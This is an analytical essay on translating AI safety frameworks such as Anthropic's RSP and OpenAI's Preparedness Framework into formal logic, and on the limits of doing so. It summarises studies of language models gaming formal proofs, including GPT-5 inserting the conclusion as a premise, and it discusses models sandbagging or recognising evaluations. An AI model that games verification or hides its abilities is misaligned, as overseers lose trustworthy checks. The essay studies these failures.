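As AiNews words it, OpenAI's clause is stricter than versions 2.2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's policy when a rival has built a dangerous model, keeps it in-house and guards it badly. OpenAI could not yet use its clause, because the rival has released nothing. Under version 2.2 Anthropic could have lowered its safeguards, because the rival had passed a threshold. Under version 3.4 Anthropic has no duty to delay.

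Such a clause specifies both what triggers it and how far the company may then lower its safeguards. A company that must stay safer than its rival still has a minimum standard, whereas one that may lower its safeguards freely has none. To rank the companies, an encoder would therefore need every condition in the original text, not just a one-sentence summary.

A framework can also let a company consider its rivals' conduct without mentioning rivals. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework left the choice of mitigations open, so the company could take into account what competitors were doing. An analyst who looked only for clauses about rivals could think the framework was stricter than it was.

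### Choosing a shared vocabulary

A solver can compare two frameworks only if their encodings share some predicates. When AWS compares two access policies, both already refer to the same accounts, files and actions. AI companies name different dangers and divide them up differently, so whoever encodes their frameworks for comparison has to decide which terms mean the same thing.

The result of a comparison can depend on whose list of dangers the encoder uses. Astra crossed the Critical cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's framework because, with the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has no cybersecurity threshold, so the comparison shows a gap at Anthropic if the encoder uses OpenAI's list.

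If the encoder starts from Anthropic's list instead, the gap appears in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic has a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. According to Coggins and colleagues, OpenAI's framework calls for research into AI going "rogue" but not for systematic evaluation. Both results are accurate, but an article that reported only one would make the company whose gap it left out look better.

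OpenAI's framework and the RSP set different thresholds for harm, as the RSP and SB 53 do. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 5,000 people would qualify, but it would probably fall short of the global catastrophes that the RSP addresses. If an encoder used OpenAI's definition as the single predicate for both documents, they would find gaps in the RSP for harms that Anthropic never meant it to cover.

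Words for safety are even harder to match. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Anthropic's recommendations call for a "strong argument". If the encoder represents both standards with one predicate, "safeguarded", the solver will treat them as equal, although nobody has shown that they are.

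It is safer to keep each company's own predicates and write the links between them as separate assumptions, such as:

- catastrophic_Anthropic → severe_OpenAI

This means that every harm Anthropic calls catastrophic is also severe in OpenAI's sense, which is plausible, while the reverse is not. The encoder can then run the comparison with stricter and looser links and report which differences appear in every run. Many pairs of frameworks would probably be incomparable, because each permits something the other forbids. A ranking would be more convenient, but it would require weighing one danger against another, and those weights can't be derived from logic.

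The two studies also had to choose a vocabulary. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a risk management framework by Campos and others, and Campos also co-wrote the scoring study. Different criteria could have produced a different ranking. Coggins and colleagues include unfair discrimination and environmental harm among the categories OpenAI's framework doesn't request evaluations for, but OpenAI wrote the framework for severe harms from a few specific capabilities. If the list of categories covered only such harms, the framework would leave out much less of it.

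## Translating policy text with language models

Encoding a policy by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues, cited below, report anecdotal evidence that an experienced coder of legal texts manages four or five pages a day. Frameworks change so often that a handmade encoding would soon be out of date. Language models can encode a policy much faster, but they sometimes get the meaning wrong, and a solver won't detect these errors.

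### From a sentence to a tested rule

Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, had language models translate part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies. The target language was defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties in which one rule can override another. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, describe how to test such a translation. Together, the two papers suggest this procedure:

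1. *Split the text into clauses.* If a piece is too long, the model may overlook details. If it is too short, the model tends to invent a new name for something it has already named.
2. *Extract a vocabulary.* The model lists the predicates that the rules will need.
3. *Write the rules.* For each clause, it identifies the conditions and whether the result is a duty, a prohibition or a permission.
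4. *Compile.* A program rejects rules that break the grammar of the formal language.
5. *Run test scenarios.* A person decides some invented cases from the text, and a program decides the same cases from the rules.
6. *Return to the text.* Where the decisions differ, the person rereads the clause, corrects the rules and runs the scenarios again.

The consumer code specifies when a company may close a customer's complaint. In one example from Horner and colleagues, the translation contained four permissions, such as one to close the complaint if the customer consents, but omitted the rule that the company must otherwise keep the complaint open. The translation therefore prohibited nothing, even though each of the four rules was fine individually. A scenario in which the company closes a complaint without meeting any of the conditions would have exposed the omission.

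Neither compiling the encoding nor running a solver on it would have exposed this error. A solver guarantees that its conclusion follows from the encoding, but it has no access to the original text, so it can't guarantee that the encoding has the same meaning as the text.

*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) describes a system that translates engineering requirements, such as those for aircraft and robots, into temporal logic. On more than 200,000 requirements, a solver confirmed that 86% of the translations were satisfiable but only 28% were equivalent to the reference translation, so most translations with the wrong meaning were still satisfiable.

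### Accuracy of recent systems

*Stratified Consistency Distillation for Natural Language Formalization* (Hou, Erata and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for training a small, cheap model to translate policy language into SMT formulas. A larger model first translates each passage ten times, and Z3 sorts the results into groups of logically equivalent formulas. If one group dominates, the method keeps a translation from it. If the results are more divided, the larger model chooses between the two biggest groups. If they are scattered, the method merges the top two translations or discards the passage. The small model then learns from the translations that remain. Some of the paper's researchers work at AWS, which also built Zelkova.

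Hou and colleagues tested the trained model on FOLIO, a set of short logic problems in English. Its first translation was equivalent to the reference 44.1% of the time, up from 15.6% before training. The best untrained model in the comparison, which was twice as large, scored 42.7%. With ten attempts, the trained model produced at least one correct translation for 55.2% of the problems, but a user without a reference wouldn't know which one was correct.

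These rates are a poor guide to how well a model would translate a safety framework. FOLIO's problems came with a ready-made vocabulary, which a framework lacks. But the models compared had at most 14 billion parameters, and frontier models would probably do much better.

In *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026) tested a different division of labour at IBM. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy once into an answer-set program, a type of logic program that handles defaults and exceptions. Four smaller models then extracted the facts from each case, and a solver applied the rules. For comparison, the same four models also decided the cases directly from the policy text.

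| Task | Cases | Correct with the policy as text | Correct with the logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline ticket and baggage costs | 300 | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 300 | 0–10% | 31% |
| Salary rules for basketball transfers | 216 | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 300 | 95–96% | 93–97% |

The tax result is suspicious because all four models scored exactly 31% with the logic program. The models differ in how well they extract facts but shared the same encoding, so the encoding probably limited their scores. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the translations of some policies. A careful reader of the tax rules might have found the missing part, but a better fact extractor would not have helped.

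Logic made no real difference to the workplace cases. The workplace rules are simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs, but it is hard to judge whether a situation falls under them. The model has to make that judgement before the solver can apply the rules. Safety frameworks contain both kinds of rule. The RSP's deadlines for Risk Reports resemble the baggage rules, while clauses with "we determine that" resemble the workplace rules.

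Contracts are worded more like safety frameworks. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) checked five confidentiality agreements against 95 guidelines that a company uses when negotiating them. This gave 475 decisions, which the company's lawyers verified. PolicyGuard turns each guideline into a formula and a list of true-or-false questions. A language model answers the questions from the contract, and the solver Z3 checks whether the contract breaks the guideline.

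With GPT-4.1 answering the questions, PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 73–76% when GPT-4.1 read the guideline and decided by itself. Most of the clauses were acceptable, so a program that approved everything would have been right 86.5% of the time. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of real violations found with the share of alarms that were correct. PolicyGuard scored 73.7 out of 100, compared with about 42 for GPT-4.1 alone. PolicyGuard was also more consistent, giving the same answer in all ten repeated runs for 97% of the decisions.

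Some of the improvement came from clearer wording rather than logic. Just adding a clearer version of each guideline to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. So a company might get part of the benefit by rewriting its rules more clearly, without running a solver.

In *Inverting the Shield*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate 16 policies from nine AI companies, along with prohibitions from four Chinese regulatory documents, into first-order logic. The company policies were usage policies, which restrict what users may do with a model and cover little of the company's own duties. The system splits each sentence into single prohibitions. For example, it turns a ban on distributing drugs or firearms into two rules, each linked to the policy it came from. It then combines rules into scenarios and writes questions to test whether a chatbot will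 break the rules.

Lu and colleagues compared these questions with ten existing test sets. Under their loosest definition of similarity, the new questions covered at least 88% of each set. Under the strictest, coverage ranged from 9% to 97%. These figures measure the range of the tests, not how accurately the system translated the policies. A mistranslated rule could still produce a useful test question, but in a search for policy defects it could produce a false alarm or hide a real conflict.

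### Valid proofs from unfaithful translations

A model that both writes an encoding and tries to prove something from it could change the encoding to make the proof work. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion, and had them write the premises and a proof for the proof checker Lean.

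When a model translated the premises and wrote the proof in one pass, 87–99% of its outputs compiled, and Kim and colleagues found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't prove what they had been told to prove. When the researchers separated the two steps, the translated premises were supposed to stay fixed while the model wrote the proof. But over three runs of every problem, GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 cases. The researchers classified 105 of these, and in 59 the new premise was the conclusion itself.

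DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the fixed premises, but some of its translations were already wrong. In one problem, a premise was about the place where someone had won, while the conclusion was about the event. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the event, although it had written in its reasoning that this "would make the theorem trivial". GPT-5 distinguished the place from the event, failed to prove the conclusion and added it as a premise. It still answered "uncertain", acknowledging that the added premise was illegitimate.

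GPT-5's additions are easy to catch by comparing the premises before and after the proof. An analyst checking a safety framework could freeze the encoding before running any queries and have a program list every later change. This wouldn't catch an error like DeepSeek-R1's, which is present from the start.

Frontier models now seem to make few errors of this kind in mathematics. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses problems that have exactly one right answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the formal version of the problem must be wrong. When GPT-5.6 Sol translated the problems, this test flagged only 1.8% of them. The true error rate could be higher, because a mistranslation that still allows only one answer would pass. A policy is also harder to translate than a mathematics problem, since the translator has to invent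 most of the vocabulary.

The same paper shows how easily a reader can miss a bad translation. Two judges examined statements that weaker models had written and the test had flagged. Both accepted 17 as faithful, but changed their minds about all 17 after learning that two answers had passed.

### How "only" claims too much

Some translations fail even though they follow the source sentence exactly. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* examines "hard deny" rules, which make a system refuse a request whatever its other components recommend. One of the researchers and three Claude models wrote such rules from only the prose descriptions of five access-control policies. A program then checked every possible request for any that the new rules would refuse but the actual policy permits.

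The comparison below covers only sentences that state an explicit restriction, with words such as "only", "except" or "unless".

| Who wrote the rules | Rules that refuse a permitted request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | 16 of 23 | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 66% |

One policy says that only members of the sales department can send, view or search invoices, but another sentence lets auditors read them. All four writers applied the word "only" too widely, so their rules refused some permitted requests. This was the usual cause of error, since other rules in the policy permitted 97% of the wrongly refused requests. In the two policies that contain such restrictions, a company using one of the four sets of rules unchecked would have refused between 16% and 78% of the requests that the policy permits.

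Confining each faulty rule to the organisation named in its section heading repaired only 11 of 79 rules. That limit can be too broad, because the auditors, for example, belong to the same organisation as the sales department.

Of the 113 rules that the Claude models wrote, 12 had the opposite problem and refused nothing, because they applied to no possible request. For example, one policy restricts "registered private receivers", but all 16 private receivers in its data are unregistered.

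The "may deploy" clause in version 2.2 of the RSP was similarly easy to mistranslate, since reading its "if" as "only if" would rule out the interim measures. An encoder has no running system to check a rule against, and so has to search the rest of the framework for exceptions.

### Putting the result back into words

A language model can also introduce errors when it explains the solver's result. In *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, Huang and Deng (2026) gave five small open models a correct verdict from Z3 and asked them to report it. Under neutral conditions, four always reported it correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Errors were much more common when the text around the verdict contained misleading claims. Warning the models about such claims reduced the errors but did not eliminate them.

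They fix this by having an ordinary program convert the verdict into the answer. For a policy, the program needs the analyst's query as input, because "unsatisfiable" is a good result when checking a guarantee and a bad one when checking a trigger. The program can use a template sentence for each query and fill in the example state. A language model can still add an explanation, as long as the reader also sees the program's answer.

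### How often human coders agree

Human translators also disagree, so a model's errors should be compared with those of humans. In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) asked three legally trained research assistants to separately encode parts of Australia's Copyright Act. In the first week, the assistants had no contact with each other. In the second, they met for two hours to agree on key terms, then encoded different sections.

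*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) repeated the exercise with two groups of four students in Bangladesh. The researchers trained both groups in a method for naming terms and writing rules. They monitored the groups on some sections and let them encode others independently.

Both experiments measured the share of terms and rules the coders had in common, once with the original wording and again after removing differences in style or matching items with the same meaning.

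| Experiment | Terms, original | Terms, tidied or matched | Rules, original | Rules, tidied or matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, no contact | 4% | 40% | 0% | 17% |
| Australia, after agreeing on terms | 58% | 85% | 1% | 39% |
| Bangladesh, independent | 47% | 58% | 18% | 38% |
| Bangladesh, monitored | 89% | 98% | 87% | 97% |

Some of the disagreement was harmless. One Australian coder used a single term for "research or study", while another split the same provisions into eight terms. Coders can also write "if A or B, then C" as one rule or as two. A solver would show that the two versions are equivalent, but the comparison of the original wording counted them as different. The coders therefore probably agreed about the meaning more often than the table suggests.

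But some participants in Bangladesh confused a rule's conditions with its consequences. The 97% agreement under monitoring is encouraging, but it may partly reflect the researchers' guidance, and two groups can agree on a wrong reading. Both experiments had too few participants to establish a general rate of human agreement.

The studies used different texts and measures, so these figures don't show whether people or models translate better. But if two trained people share only 17% or 38% of their rules, a model that loses points for departing from one expert's encoding of a legal text may have made either an error or a defensible choice. *Cod(e)ifying The Law* (Escher et al., 2022) also found considerable variation in how legal experts and programmers encode the same statute.

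A mistake in an encoding can be expensive if nobody catches it. Witt and colleagues cite Australia's "robodebt" system, which contained legal errors and issued hundreds of thousands of false welfare debts. The government later agreed to a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

### Checking an encoding against its text

A basic check is to link every rule to the policy sentence it translates. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) numbers a policy's requirements, then checks that each has at least one rule and that each rule belongs to a requirement. This finds skipped sentences and rules with no basis in the policy. It wouldn't have found the omission in the complaints example, where the sentence had four rules but needed five.

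The same system also uses back-translation. A language model describes a rule in ordinary English without seeing the original sentence, and the system compares this description with the source. If the translation has changed "may" to "must", the description should reveal the error. Back-translation could miss errors, though, when a predicate's name suggests more than the rule checks. For example, the language model might describe "safeguardsAdequate" as a check on whether safeguards are adequate, even if the encoding sets it to true for every AI model.

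Another check is to have two people or models translate the policy separately and ask a solver whether the results are equivalent. As with a comparison of two companies' frameworks, they need a shared vocabulary first. The word "unless" shows how such a test works. Suppose the toy company with the 100-point test rewords its second rule and keeps its third:

- Rule 2: We will not deploy a model that scores above 60 unless its safeguards are in place.
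- Rule 3: If a model scores above 80, we will not deploy it.

Translator A treats "unless" as a condition within rule 2. Deployment is then forbidden in these cases:

- forbidden_A = (score > 60 and not safeguarded) or score > 80

Translator B follows a pattern that Cristani and colleagues use for a traffic rule, which forbids U-turns at traffic lights unless a sign permits them. They write a general prohibition and a separate permission for drivers who see the sign. Translator B likewise writes "if the score is above 60, deployment is forbidden" and "if the safeguards are in place, deployment is permitted". In the logic they use, an explicit permission blocks any prohibition of the same action, unless the encoder ranks the prohibition higher. Translator B hasn't ranked the rules, so the permission also blocks rule 3:

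- forbidden_B = (score > 60 or score > 80) and not safeguarded

If the translators compare only their versions of rule 2, the solver finds no difference. Both forbid deployment when the score is above 60 and the safeguards are missing. To compare the whole policy, they reuse the query for testing two readings of a sentence and look for a case that only one translation forbids. The solver returns "satisfiable", with a case such as:

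- score = 85
- safeguarded = true

Translator A's version forbids the company to deploy this model, and Translator B's version allows it. The company's drafters can resolve the disagreement without reading any logic by saying whether they would release a model that scores 85 if its safeguards were in place. Rule 3 contains no exception, so they will presumably say no. Translator B can then rank rule 3 above the permission, or limit the permission to scores of 80 or below. After either change, the query returns "unsatisfiable".

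Two equivalent translations can both be wrong, because translators can make the same mistake. In the audit of "hard deny" rules, there were 15 sentences for which every writer who translated the sentence produced a faulty rule. Using models from different companies might make shared errors less likely, but they would all still be reading the same misleading sentence.

Scenarios answered by the drafters are a better defence, because the drafters know what the policy was meant to do. Their answers can also expose assumptions that a translator considered too obvious to write down. Drafters have limited time, so it makes sense to begin with cases where two translations disagree. They should also answer some cases where the translations agree, in case both are wrong.

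Repairing one rule can break another, so the drafters' answers are worth keeping as a permanent test set. *SCOPE* (2026), a system that compiles written policies into programs, uses a model to make repairs. It gives that model both the cases the program got wrong and those it got right, with instructions not to change any of the correct results. A company could also rerun the test set whenever it amends its framework and review any answer that changes.

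One of the first questions to Anthropic about the RSP could be whether a heavily redacted Risk Report on Mythos 5.2 needs a full external review, now that Anthropic has declared the automated-research threshold met. The answer would rule out at least one of the three readings of "highly capable", and the encoder could record that answer beside the rule.

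## What a formal encoding leaves out

A solver uses only the variables in an encoding and the values people give them. Its result does not reflect why the drafters left a word vague, how good the evidence for a value is, who gains from choosing that value, or which dangers the person writing the encoding never thought of. Formalization can address some of these problems well and others only partly.

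### Open texture

The philosopher of law H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that the general words in rules have an "open texture". They clearly apply to familiar cases, but there are always others on which competent readers can disagree. In Hart's best-known example, a rule banning vehicles from a park plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is less clear whether it covers an electric toy car.

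Hart gave two reasons why better drafting can't remove this uncertainty. Rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Someone who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet may never have weighed quiet against children's play. When a child first brings a toy car, the rule-maker has to choose between the two, and that choice makes the rule's aim more definite.

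Hart added that rule-makers could settle everything in advance if the world had a finite number of features and they knew every way these could combine. An encoding describes such a world, with a fixed list of variables whose combinations a solver can search. In practice, cases keep arising that the rule-makers did not foresee. Anthropic recalls that language models were essentially chat interfaces when it wrote its first policy in 2023, whereas they can now browse the web and carry out long tasks. Someone who wrote "for all models *m*" in an encoding that year would have had little reason to ask whether a team of cooperating AI agents counted as a model.

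Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as "report within 15 days", from broader standards or principles, such as "act promptly". *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the two for regulating advanced AI. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, but they adapt less well to change and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles and adding rules over time, because the risks are poorly understood and many safety practices are new.

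Anthropic's experience led it in the same direction. In an appendix to version 3.4 of the RSP, Anthropic writes that for future capabilities, "a specific list of controls is overly rigid", and it prefers to specify what a developer should have to argue. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite that produced version 3.0, says in *responsible scaling policy v3* (2026) that lists make sense for the ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic already operates, but that nobody knows enough to write one for much more capable models.

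Karnofsky also describes how a commitment can distort priorities. The ASL-3 security standard led Anthropic to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its network. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

The reply is that judgement predicates let an encoding keep vague terms vague. Leaving out its timing, the RSP's lead commitment becomes:

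- mustDelay = highlyCapable and clearEvidence and significantLead and not strongArgument

This formula doesn't make any of the four terms more precise, so Anthropic keeps the same flexibility. But it shows more clearly than the prose that Anthropic decides all four, and that no part of the commitment depends on a measurement or an outsider's opinion.

Naming who decides doesn't help with a case that nobody foresaw, because the predicate may be the wrong one. The company could record each hard decision and its reasons in the encoding, much as courts build up precedents. After a few years, readers might learn more from these decisions than from the original clause, and some could become rules, as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

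The argument for principles is weaker when applied to a company's own framework. It assumes that developers' incentives don't match the public interest, so regulators and third parties should closely watch how developers apply the principles. Under the RSP, the company that wrote the standard usually also judges its own compliance.

### Values that rest on weak evidence

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) analyses the first version of the RSP as a measurement model, which links something that can't be observed directly to things that can. For example, an official might estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending from their criminal history. The RSP similarly estimated catastrophic risk from an AI model's test results. A measure is valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture, and reliable if it gives consistent results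 across evaluators and contexts. A solver checks neither property, because it takes test results as given.

Kasirzadeh is particularly concerned about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The results depend on the testers' skill and creativity, and nobody can try every possible input. People may also use the model differently after its release. A pass therefore means only that these testers didn't find a problem, but an encoding would record it as "redTeamPassed = true".

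The model can also affect the measurement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, and that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common. A model that recognises a test could behave differently during it.

An encoding can allow for measurement error if someone can put a limit on it. Suppose the toy company requires safeguards for every model with a measured score of 40 or more, but the test can understate a model's true ability by up to 10 points:

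- measured ≥ true − 10
- measured ≥ 40 → safeguarded

The company wants every model with a true ability of 40 or more to have safeguards. The solver returns a counterexample with a true ability of 49, a measured score of 39 and no safeguards. If the company lowers the trigger to a measured score of 30, the solver returns "unsatisfiable", so the guarantee holds.

But if a model may be hiding its abilities, nobody knows how large the error is. When the encoder replaces the 10 with an unknown number, the solver finds a counterexample for every trigger above zero. The company can then guarantee that dangerous models have safeguards only by requiring safeguards for all models.

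Kasirzadeh suggests that, until evaluations improve, developers set thresholds more conservatively, test more extensively before deployment and release models in stages. Lowering the trigger to 30 is a simple version of the first suggestion. But precautions can take staff away from other work. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He is unsure whether making the models so resistant to jailbreaks was worth the effort. Logic can't settle that question because the answer depends on how likely the harm was and what else the staff could have done.

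The definition of the harm can be as debatable as the evidence. The first RSP gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model, as examples of a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh found no rigorous justification for these figures and warned that a company could argue for a higher death toll to put its system in a lower risk category. California's SB 53 uses more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, which is just as easy to encode.

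### Pressure on the deciders

Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. Writing in a personal capacity, he describes how the old RSP affected the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the highest thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow down alone. He believed this could be extremely damaging to Anthropic and bring little public benefit.

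Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and similar pressure to declare that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He wanted the policy changed, so his account isn't neutral, but outsiders rarely get such a direct description from someone involved.

The pressure came mainly from the consequence of crossing the threshold, which sharper triggers wouldn't have changed. Wording affects how people can give in to that pressure. They can interpret a vague trigger generously or, if the trigger is a number, choose a favourable test, postpone the test or propose a new threshold. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup varied so much with the choice of analysis that a company wanting an estimate below a limit of 2 could probably find a defensible method that produced one.

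A sharp trigger makes this easier to detect, because critics can dispute a published number and the method behind it. But they need the data, and Anthropic redacted much of it from METR's study.

Spreading the consequences over several steps would probably help more than changing the wording. Suppose a company must accept delays costing $100 million once its measured speedup reaches 2. Reporting 1.97 instead of 2 saves the whole amount. If the company instead faces ten steps costing $10 million each, the same small change saves at most $10 million. A solver can find abrupt jumps in obligations by searching for two states that differ slightly in one measurement but greatly in what the company must do.

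Vagueness causes problems inside a company too. According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard should stop even technically sophisticated employees who were authorised to access the weights. He considers the stricter reading unrealistic in the time available and thinks Anthropic probably meets the looser one even without its limits on network traffic. Someone encoding the standard would have had to ask which employees counted, which would have exposed the disagreement. Anthropic would then have had to choose between a target it couldn't reach in time and one that required little of it, or write a new one.

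### Drafting to pass the check

If analysts publish the defects they find, companies may make the cheapest repair that removes the defect from the list. Karnofsky warns of "goodharting", in which people who find a safety requirement unreasonable work hard to satisfy its letter rather than its spirit. Each of the four defects has a repair of this kind:

| Defect | Cheap repair | Effect |
|---|---|---|
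| Gap | Add "in all other cases, we will consider appropriate measures" | The company has a duty in every state, but it can fulfil it just by considering something |
| Conflict | Change one "will" to "aim to" | The company has one commitment fewer |
| Unreachable condition | Delete the clause | The case that the drafters had in mind stays uncovered |
| Ambiguous trigger | Add "as determined by the company" | Every case has an answer, and the company chooses it |

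In the extreme case, a company could delete its whole policy. An empty policy has no conflicts, unreachable conditions or ambiguous triggers, so only the search for gaps would find a problem.

The best defence is to run a change-impact analysis on each repair. A good repair of a conflict removes a duty only in the states where the two duties clash, whereas changing "will" to "aim to" removes it in every state. The analysis would list the other states where the company no longer has to act. To catch the repair in the last row, the encoder must also treat the company's determination as one of its choices.

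Companies could also respond to scrutiny by promising less. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that firms resist clear triggers because ambiguity preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors, and because managers want to keep their freedom to decide.

Karnofsky favours fewer commitments for a different reason. He thinks a company can seldom be confident that a promise about the future will turn out to be good for safety. He would like companies to compete on the quality of their Risk Reports and Roadmaps rather than on the wording of their policies. He says that people at Anthropic discussing a change to its safeguards often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next public report update, which discouraged risky changes without forbidding any. A formal encoding would represent this practice only as a duty to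 publish.

If Karnofsky is right, the policy texts that a solver checks are the less important documents. But he also says that these policies depend on people inside the company who take them seriously, and that he never thought they should be designed to work without them. Outsiders often can't tell how much influence those people have. The guarantees in the text matter most to readers who can't rely on the company's good intentions.

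### Who interprets, judges and rewrites the policy

Under version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, handles reports of possible breaches and, with the chief executive, proposes policy changes to the Board. The same person can therefore interpret a trigger, help decide whether it has been met and propose rewriting it. An encoding shows this overlap only if it records who makes each decision as well as the predicates.

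The RSP includes some checks on this power. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously and to someone other than the officer. A report about the officer must go to at least one Board member. The yearly third-party review of procedures doesn't cover "substantive outcomes", so the reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report came out on time without judging whether its conclusions were right. Kasirzadeh wants stronger accountability specifically when a developer mistakenly classifies a dangerous model as safe.

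Amendments are hard to represent fairly. If the encoding lets the company amend the policy at any time, every promise becomes "we will do this or change the policy", and the solver's result will be that the policy guarantees nothing. That would be true of any text its author can change, so it wouldn't distinguish a good framework from a bad one. It is more useful to ask how hard the policy is to amend.

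Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time. He began pushing for version 3.0 in February 2025, and it took a year of hard work. Smaller amendments have been much quicker. Anthropic issued four between 2 April and 8 July 2026, two of which changed the threshold for automated research. Changing a threshold can remove a duty just as a complete rewrite can, so the slow rewrite is weak evidence that duties are hard to remove.

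The RSP has no waiting period for amendments that weaken a duty, and adding one is one possible remedy. If such amendments took effect only after 90 days, an encoder could treat existing duties as fixed for that long, and outsiders would have time to object.

### Anthropic's pauses in November 2026

A company can also do more than its policy requires. Besides the pause in general releases, Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay lasts at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights.

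Amodei said that no specific security incident or concern had prompted Anthropic's delay in training its latest AI model, and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

No duty in version 3.4 of the RSP appears to have required either pause:

| Part of the policy | Did it require the pauses? |
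|---|---|
| Lead commitment | Probably not. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, but Amodei wrote that leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" |
| Matching commitment | Probably not. Anthropic would need strong evidence that all the relevant competitors can show they have contained the risk, and Amodei gave no such reason |
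| Upleveling commitment | No. It doesn't require Anthropic to delay |
| Risk Reports | No. Anthropic must explain a decision to continue, but this doesn't oblige it to stop |
| Statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | No. It leaves Anthropic free to pause or continue |

Private evidence about competitors could change the first two answers, but Amodei's own description of the steps as voluntary supports this reading.

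Both before and after the announcement, a solver would have shown that Anthropic was free to train and release its next model. Both results would have been correct, but neither would have predicted what the company did. In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't believe any frontier company would pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like the RSP. The November delay doesn't contradict this, since the policy doesn't seem to have caused it.

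It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Answering that would require seeing the company's internal schedule.

Investors don't seem to have minded the pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news. Karnofsky feared that a pause could badly damage the company, but he was thinking of one that might last for years. One day's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to that.

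Amodei's essay also contains an if-then commitment that isn't in the RSP, so encoding only the RSP would miss it. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This would be easy to write as a formula, but the trigger is a belief held inside the company, so the public couldn't tell whether the condition had been met. The training delay has a similar problem. In the passage announcing it, Amodei refers to a higher standard of alignment and security without defining it, so outsiders may learn that training has resumed but not whether Anthropic met the standard.

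### Several companies at once

Policies that work separately can fail together. Suppose two companies, A and B, both have dangerous models, and each promises to keep its safeguards in place unless its rival lacks them:

- Company A: safeguarded_B → safeguarded_A
- Company B: safeguarded_A → safeguarded_B

If companies A and B each promise to keep safeguards as long as the other does, a solver finds no fault in either promise by itself. Together, the promises allow either both companies to have safeguards or neither. If B's safeguards fail for a week and A drops its own in response, B no longer has to restore them. With more than two companies, each promising to keep safeguards as long as all the others do, no company is breaking its promise once two lack safeguards.

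Real clauses about rivals, such as the footnote in version 2.2 of the RSP, contain more conditions. These would make the bad state harder to reach, but finding out how much harder requires encoding several companies' policies together.

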